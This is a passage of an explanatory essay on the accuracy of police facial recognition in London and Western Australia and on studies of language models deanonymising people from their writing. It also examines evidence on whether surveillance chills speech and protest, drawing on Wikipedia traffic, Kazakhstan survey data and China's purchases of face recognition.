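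These figures are easy to misread. Extracting data about humans includes recognising a face in a crowd, but it could also include detecting a pedestrian so that a car can brake. A patent doesn't show that anyone built the system, let alone that a government used it. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, not their share of the field, so growth in the whole field could account for part of it. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* notes that publication counts miss classified work and unpublished company research.

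### What police forces disclose

Recent deployment figures are more concrete, but they come only from places that publish them. In 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than a million faces in Westminster, London's main tourist district, in 34 deployments that led to 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. In Croydon, south London, the force fixed cameras to lampposts and similar structures for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

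Police made about 37 arrests per 100,000 faces scanned in Croydon, and fewer than 15 in Westminster. A trial by London's rail police led to none. It cost £320,000, scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The number of faces scanned is a reasonable measure of how many times the police checked someone, but a poor predictor of how many wanted people they will find.

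Police also run searches after a crime, using an image from a security camera or a phone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites UK police inspectors' figure of 291,341 such searches.

NIST's Grother, who works on the US government's face recognition tests, distinguishes identification from investigation in his slides. Live cameras do identification, where a score has to clear a threshold to count as a match. In investigation, the software can return the most similar faces for a person to review, however low their scores. If the offender isn't in the database, every face on that list belongs to the wrong person, which is a good reason to treat the result as a lead that needs other evidence.

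### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition software can make two kinds of error. A false match links photos of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photos of the same person. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so the rate of either error means little without the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In its one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in results from March 2026, an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 missed 1.1% of genuine matches between border photos when the threshold was set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

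In one-to-many tests, the software searches a database for a face, which is closer to what police cameras do. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) summarises results from July 2024, in which the leading algorithms missed between 0.11% and 0.15% of the people they should have found. Companies including IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in a newer round this August.

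NIST warned in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that low error rates depend on good photos of cooperative people. Someone who poses for a police photo is much easier to recognise than someone walking past a camera van in the rain with their head down.

### Differences between groups

Both kinds of error can affect some groups more than others, but for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says missed matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height can fail on very tall or very short people. Better photography should reduce both problems.

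False match rates can differ between groups even when every photo is excellent. An algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, for example because the training images contained too few faces from that group. Using the same match threshold for everyone then produces more false matches in that group.

To measure how false match rates differ between groups, NIST compares portraits of different people who share the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets one threshold for each algorithm so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, then calculates the rate for each group. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 for young men from eastern Europe and 20 in 100,000 for older women from east Africa, the overall rate would not show this twentyfold difference. In 2019, NIST found that differences between groups were much larger for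 false matches than for missed ones, and that many but not all algorithms had them. The most accurate algorithms are likely to have smaller differences.

The makeup of a watchlist also affects these differences. NIST notes that they grow in one-to-many searches if the affected group appears both in the database and among the people being searched for. A black passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on the list if it contains many black people, so the same software could produce different racial gaps in two cities with different watchlists.

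### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom 50 are on a watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wanted people | 45 | 5 |
| 99,950 other people | About 100 | About 99,850 |

The system gives about 145 alerts, and 45 of them are right:

45 ÷ (45 + 100) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the people the system flags are the wrong people, even though it correctly ignores 99.9% of those who aren't wanted. This happens because the base rate is low. Only one person in 2,000 in the crowd is wanted, so a small error rate among the other 1,999 produces more alerts than a high detection rate among the wanted.

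About 82% of alerts would be correct if the crowd contained 500 wanted people, but only about 4% would be if it contained five. The software is the same in both cases, so a company cannot honestly promise police that a fixed share of its alerts will be correct.

The chance of a false alert also depends on the size of the watchlist. If the list has 10,000 names and each comparison has a one-in-10-million chance of a false match, a passer-by has roughly a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alert. Doubling the list would roughly double that chance. This calculation treats a search as 10,000 separate comparisons, though NIST says some algorithms do not work this way. It still shows why a false-match rate of one in a million, which sounds excellent for a passport gate, could be far too high for a busy street.

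### One deployment, several error rates

Real police figures are now much better than those in the example. The table compares the Metropolitan Police's results for the year to September 2025 with those from a five-month trial in Western Australia that police reported in November 2026. The London figures come from POST and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the Australian figures from Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026).

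| | London | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 1.38 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 962 | 122 |

Someone who isn't on the list and is about to walk past the camera would want to know the first share, while an officer deciding whether to stop a person needs the second.

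The Australian system gave about twice as many false alerts per face as the London one, but the share of its alerts that were false was more than six times as high. The rest of the difference arises because correct alerts were over three times as common per face in London. The London crowds may have included more people on the watchlist, or the London system may have been better at finding them.

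Police usually report errors as a share of faces scanned, which gives the smallest number. South West Londoner instead uses London deployment records to report false alerts as a share of all alerts, and finds a fall from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is exactly seven in eight, so it may be based on very few alerts.

Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people London's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Nearly all the alerts could still be correct, because watchlists also include people the police want to check on. In one case, cameras picked out a convicted stalker who was under a court order not to hide his browsing history. Officers found he was using a private browsing app, and he went to prison. The police count an alert like that as correct and useful, but critics can reasonably ask how many people on the list pose a serious threat, which the accuracy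 rate doesn't measure.

Arrests are also a poor measure of accuracy because they depend on what officers do after the alert. In London, 54% of alerts did not lead to an arrest, but very few of those alerts were false matches. It is unclear whether alerts led to all 122 arrests in the Australian trial (EconoTimes, *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified*, 2026).

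None of these figures includes missed matches, because police have no record of wanted people who walk past a camera without triggering an alert. The lack of arrests in the rail trial could mean that no wanted people came through the stations or that the cameras failed to recognise them. A force could estimate how often the system misses people by putting volunteers' photos on the watchlist, sending the volunteers through the crowd, and counting how many it detects.

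### Eight out of ten

Eight of London's ten false alerts that year involved black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Ten false alerts is a small sample, but whether chance could easily explain at least eight of them being for black people depends on who walked past the cameras. If everyone scanned had the same risk of a false alert, this would happen about 5% of the time in a crowd that was half black and about 1% of the time in one that was 40% black. It would almost never happen in a crowd that matched London's population, which is roughly 14% black. The crowds probably did not match that population, because the police do not deploy cameras evenly across London, but black people would have had to make up about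 half of those scanned for chance to be a plausible explanation.

A real difference could come from the make-up of the watchlist rather than from the algorithm. Telling which was responsible would require data on the ethnicity of the people scanned and of those on the list. Collecting this data for everyone scanned would make the system more intrusive, since the police say they immediately delete the biometrics of anyone who isn't a match.

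The harm from a false alert depends on how officers respond. The police say they did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. In an earlier case, according to South West Londoner, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge, but the High Court found in 2026 that the force's policy complied with human rights law, as the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes.

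### Identifying people by what they write

Cameras can recognise only people who walk past them, whereas a language model can work from text. It can use the text to infer an attribute, such as someone's age, job or politics, or, as a separate task, to identify the person.

A few attributes can be enough to identify someone without their name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the combination of postcode, date of birth and sex was unique for 87% of Americans, and that knowing where someone was at four different times could single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. An agency that buys location data without names may therefore be able to identify most of the people in it.

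Until recently, matching people by their writing took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it automatically. They set a confidence threshold below which the model made no guess. They measured precision, the share of the model's guesses that were right, and recall, the share of people it correctly identified.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
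|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match two halves of a Reddit user's history, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The differences between tasks matter as much as the best result. In the film test, the models could use only people's opinions of films, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for those users but 48% for users with ten or more films in common. Someone who posts little, or posts about different things in different places, is still fairly hard to find.

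A larger pool made matching only moderately harder. At 90% precision, the model found 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55% in the full pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would find about 27% in a pool of 100 million, but that extrapolates to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

The researchers also gave some models web access and asked them to name people directly. A model correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. It also appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in interviews that Anthropic published after removing identifying details. The researchers checked those nine matches by hand and could not confirm them all.

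These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. To be able to check the matches, the researchers mostly used accounts whose owners had linked them to their real names, then removed the links. These owners had little reason to be careful about hiding who they were. Splitting one account into two also makes the halves more alike than a main account and a secret one would be.

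These results also depend on the base rate, which is the share of people searched for who have a match among the candidates. In the table, everyone had a match. At 99% precision and 45% recall, 1,000 searches give about 450 right answers and five wrong ones. If only ten of the 1,000 people had an account in the pool, the model would find four or five of them. Even if it still made only five wrong guesses, about half of its answers would be wrong. An investigator who tries to match every anonymous critic to a list of government employees could falsely accuse many of those employees.

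Inferring attributes for a whole population has the same weakness. In the earlier example, an agency searches data on 5 million people for likely protesters. If 1% are likely to protest, and the model is right about 90% of them and 90% of everyone else, it would correctly flag 45,000 people and wrongly flag 495,000. Only about 8% of the flagged names would be right. The model may also greatly overestimate the chance that each name is right. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated their probability of being right by between 20% and 60%. Officers also can't check a flagged name by comparing a face with a photo, as they can with a facial recognition match.

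### When the match is right

More accurate software would have spared Thompson half an hour with the police. It would also make it easier to identify everyone at a demonstration, or the author of an anonymous post about an employer. A missed match counts as an error in every test, but these people are often safer when the software fails to identify them.

Low error rates also encourage police to use a system more. The Metropolitan Police reported its 0.0003% false-alert rate and announced more deployments in the same statement. If the force scanned 100 times as many faces and nothing else changed, it would get about 1,000 false alerts a year and more than 200,000 correct ones. Most people would probably welcome the correct alerts if the watchlist contained violent offenders, but fear them if it contained organisers of lawful protests.

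## Does being watched change what people say and do?

Most studies find that people say and look up slightly less when they think the government is watching. There is also evidence that face recognition weakens unrest in China, but this evidence can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or the police reached the organisers first.

### Why a chill is hard to measure

Chilling effects are hard to prove because they consist of things people didn't do, such as searches they didn't make or marches they skipped. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on the resulting dilemma. If courts believed everyone who said that surveillance had deterred them, anyone could establish a chill, but it is often impossible to prove what people would otherwise have said.

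Fear can also distort the evidence, because someone who is afraid to criticise the government may be afraid to admit that to a researcher. And if people stopped criticising it years ago, researchers who look for a change in their behaviour now will find none.

### What people report

The simplest way to find out whether being watched changes behaviour is to ask people. Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights*, a 2026 submission to a UN expert, describes activists who feared that the authorities had bugged their offices, tapped their phones and tracked their movements. Stress and self-censorship made it harder for them to meet, make calls, organise protests and raise money. Some activists in exile stopped contacting family and friends.

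This testimony shows what fear of surveillance can do to someone's life, but not how common such effects are, because Amnesty looks for people whom surveillance has harmed. The account of bugged offices comes from research in Belarus published in 2016, so we can learn little about AI from it.

Surveys can estimate how common self-censorship is. Strategic Study India (2016) reports an American survey in which about a third of the people who had heard of the government's surveillance programmes said they had changed their habits, and 13% said they had avoided certain terms. The survey had no comparison group, and people may misremember or exaggerate how much they changed.

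### Reminding people of surveillance

Survey experiments remind a random subset of respondents that the government may be watching, then compare them with the rest. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports such an experiment, run with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One group read that the government might be able to see their online activity, another read that encryption protected their data, and a control group read ordinary instructions.

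Everyone was then asked whether three things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They could also choose "prefer not to answer", which about 30% of the control group did on each question.

The reminder raised the share of non-answers by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest. It had no effect on a question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not make people less willing to answer questions in general. The assurance of privacy made no detectable difference, perhaps because people didn't believe it.

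People who followed foreign media reacted more strongly, with a rise of 6.1 points compared with 0.9 for everyone else, perhaps because they know better which opinions are risky. But they were also more willing to answer in general, so the others may already have been keeping quiet.

This experiment measures the effect of reminding people about surveillance, not of surveillance itself. The control group also lived in a country that had arrested thousands of people after protests in January 2022. Some of the group's non-answers may have come from fear, and others from having no opinion. The 3.3-point difference that Karpa found could therefore be a small addition to a much larger chilling effect.

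*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) compared digital surveillance with human informers. More than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about a campus issue involving digital surveillance, informers or no surveillance. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or protest, and made them expect fewer other people to join in. Informers also clearly reduced students' trust in other people and their sense that the government was legitimate, whereas digital surveillance had little or no effect on either. A government could therefore expand digital surveillance with less resistance, although the students were only describing what they would do.

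Xu also used a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the authorities sharply increased online surveillance and censorship. People interviewed afterwards were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government. Surveillance, censorship and anger about the disaster all increased at the same time, so any of them could have caused the change.

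People censor themselves even without an authoritarian government. Fisher (2016) reports on Elizabeth Stoycheff's American study of Facebook users, in which people who believed they had "nothing to hide" were the most likely to hold back minority opinions.

### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

Before-and-after studies record what people actually did. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA's online surveillance suddenly gave millions of people reason to think someone might be monitoring what they read.

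Penney examined monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related terms on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". The statistical model estimates both a sudden jump and a change of direction:

views = starting level + (old trend × months) + jump in June 2013 + (change in trend × months since June)

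Visits fell immediately by just over 30%. The estimated fall is just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had huge peaks in visits during two wars in Gaza. Visits to the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but fell by about 26,000 a month after June 2013.

There was no group of readers whom the news could not have reached, so Penney compared different sets of articles instead.

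| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and similar subjects | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Wikipedia's total traffic fell 15% that month, which could account for more than half of the fall in traffic to its terrorism articles. Penney attributes the remaining 10 or so percentage points to surveillance.

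Penney compares the fall in views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles with the fall for domestic security articles. The comparison relies on the first fall being statistically significant and the second not, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The gap is more convincing after adjusting for correlation between consecutive months, with falls of 25% and 7% respectively.

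The main rival explanation is that the news changed what people were curious about. Strategic Study India suggests that months of stories about the NSA may have distracted readers from terrorism. Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, so some of the decline could be a return to normal.

A different problem affects the long decline after June. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only visits from desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Because that shift was gradual, it is a good explanation for the slow decline, though not for a sudden fall. Penney contrasts the decline with growth across all of Wikipedia, but the site-wide figures included visits from phones.

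The Hamas article also shows that curiosity can outweigh fear. Although "Hamas" was on the government's list, the article had more than 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. Raters had judged how sensitive each term was, so the researchers could compare searches that might interest the government with more ordinary ones. Searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5%, according to Penney. General search traffic kept growing, and StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) calls it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

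News about the NSA could have displaced other searches here too. But according to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches such as "escorts". That fits fear of the government better, since we might expect people who had simply become more private to cut back on those searches as well.

The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. StatsChat describes an effect in the US only, but Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* cites a later version of the study that found a fall across the US and 40 of its trading partners. People abroad had good reason to worry about an American agency that collects foreign intelligence, so they were not a reliable control group.

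The effect may also have been brief. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches soon returned to their normal pace. Penney's Wikipedia data suggest a longer effect, but the move to phones could explain that part of the result.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

None of these studies separates AI from other surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by studying what happened after Chinese police bought face recognition software. It combines records of government purchases with 9,267 incidents of local unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were political demands and threats, such as threatened boycotts.

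When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases increased only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been mainly reacting to it.

Something else could cause both unrest and purchases, such as an economic boom that brings disputes as well as tax revenue. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but is outside the police's control. They used a statistical procedure to select the conditions that best predicted unrest from 18 measures, including thunder and rainfall, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted by the weather also led to more purchases, by up to 0.38 standard deviations. This method assumes that the weather affects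 purchases only through unrest. It could also affect them through local incomes, but adjusting for income and government revenue made little difference.

To test whether the software reduced later unrest, Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in protest-friendly weather in places with different amounts of police AI. Simply comparing levels of unrest could make it look as if the software causes protests, because police buy more of it in places with more unrest. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather-related rise in unrest by about a quarter. For example, if such weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, it would bring about six in a place with that much more AI.

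The reduction was larger, at least half, where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. It is therefore unlikely that governments keen on new technology were simply better at preventing unrest.

The estimated one-quarter reduction in unrest applies when conditions favour unrest, not overall. In average weather, places with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction was significant only at the 10% level.

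The purchases were not random either. Police who bought AI may also have changed their tactics, for instance by detaining organisers or sending officers to likely trouble spots sooner. Adjusting for the number of police hired hardly changed the result, but the researchers did not adjust for arrests or tactics.

Another possibility is that police with more AI became better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think censorship is unlikely to explain their findings, partly because their counts closely match those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. But in an experiment published in 2014, King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese sites censored posts about protests much more often than other posts, so censorship is hard to rule out completely.

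Even if the software reduced unrest, it may not have done so by frightening people. Police could use it to identify people after a protest, follow suspects or deter others from joining, but the evidence on how they use it is anecdotal. If an officer arrests an organiser the night before a march, the march may not happen even though everyone else was willing to come.

### Fear or early intervention?

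*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, tries to separate these explanations. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, then compared the cameras' locations with data on 136,330 protests and on cities' purchases of face recognition.

Cameras had no reliable effect on protest across whole cities, though they should reduce it even without face recognition if being visibly watched is what deters people. There were fewer protests within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, but some seem to have moved a few hundred metres away. Cities with more face recognition had considerably fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.

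The study's explanation is that face recognition lets the authorities find organisers and intervene before a protest grows. This is plausible, but the city-level result is a correlation, and the study has no direct observations of the interventions. Fear could still matter, since people who hear that the police arrested an organiser may stay at home next time. To separate the effect of fear from that of police intervention, researchers would need arrest records and data on what people knew about the technology.

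### Could AI surveillance stop social progress?

Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier make a much stronger claim in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. They expect AI to combine face recognition, digital tracking and large databases so that authorities can notice almost any offence and punish it immediately. They expect this to make people more conformist, and write that "social progress becomes impossible" to the extent that surveillance prevents experiments with new ways of living.

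Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were both once widely considered immoral as well as illegal. Some people broke the law anyway, others saw that the results were not terrible, and attitudes changed before the law did. If the police had caught every offender, far fewer people could have set that example.

The effects measured so far are much weaker than predicted. Google searches fell by about 5%, and the drop may have been brief. In Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance silenced about three more people in every hundred. Cameras alone did not reduce protest across Chinese cities.

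Penney and Schneier could fairly reply that these studies didn't test the kind of system they describe, which would punish people every time. Nobody in the US expected a fine for reading about dirty bombs. A small average effect can also mean a large loss if the few people who hold back are the ones who would have started a movement. Most of the studies covered only weeks or months, while attitudes to same-sex relationships changed over decades.

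Still, "impossible" seems too strong, because people can argue for changing a law without breaking it and can learn from places where the law is different. To block both routes, surveillance would have to suppress debate as well as illegal behaviour. That is a real danger under a government that already punishes critics, but the American evidence does not show that surveillance alone is enough to do this.

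### Is it coercion if nobody made a threat?

A camera records people whether or not they behave as the government wants, so it is not a threat in Nozick's sense, which requires a condition. Someone who stays away from a march for fear of cameras may still feel coerced, even if no official has threatened them.

A threat can be unspoken. If a government regularly arrests its critics and lets everyone know that it can read their messages, citizens can work out that criticising it may get them arrested. Karpa notes that authoritarian governments deliberately signal their ability to watch and repress people. Someone in Kazakhstan who declines to say whether protest is justified may well be coerced, unless they simply have no opinion.

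By contrast, it is hard to say what threat the Wikipedia readers faced, because Penney found little sign that the government had punished anyone for reading an article. Readers may have worried about ending up on a list or about someone misunderstanding their interest. Those fears could be reasonable, and the surveillance could be wrong for other reasons, such as invading their privacy, but calling it coercion would use the word far more broadly than usual.

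American courts have been reluctant to accept challenges to surveillance based on fear alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" did not entitle people to challenge an army programme that monitored protesters against the Vietnam War. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* explains that later cases narrowed this rule, for example by suggesting that people might have a stronger case if the government shared what it had collected.

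The European Court of Human Rights has said, in a passage that Amnesty International quotes, that without proper safeguards the mere threat of surveillance can directly interfere with the right to privacy. That lets people complain before anyone has punished them. But the court was ruling on privacy, and surveillance can interfere with privacy without coercing anyone.

A measured fall in searches or protests is not enough to show whether people were coerced. Researchers would also have to find out what the authorities did to people they identified, and whether the people who held back knew about it.
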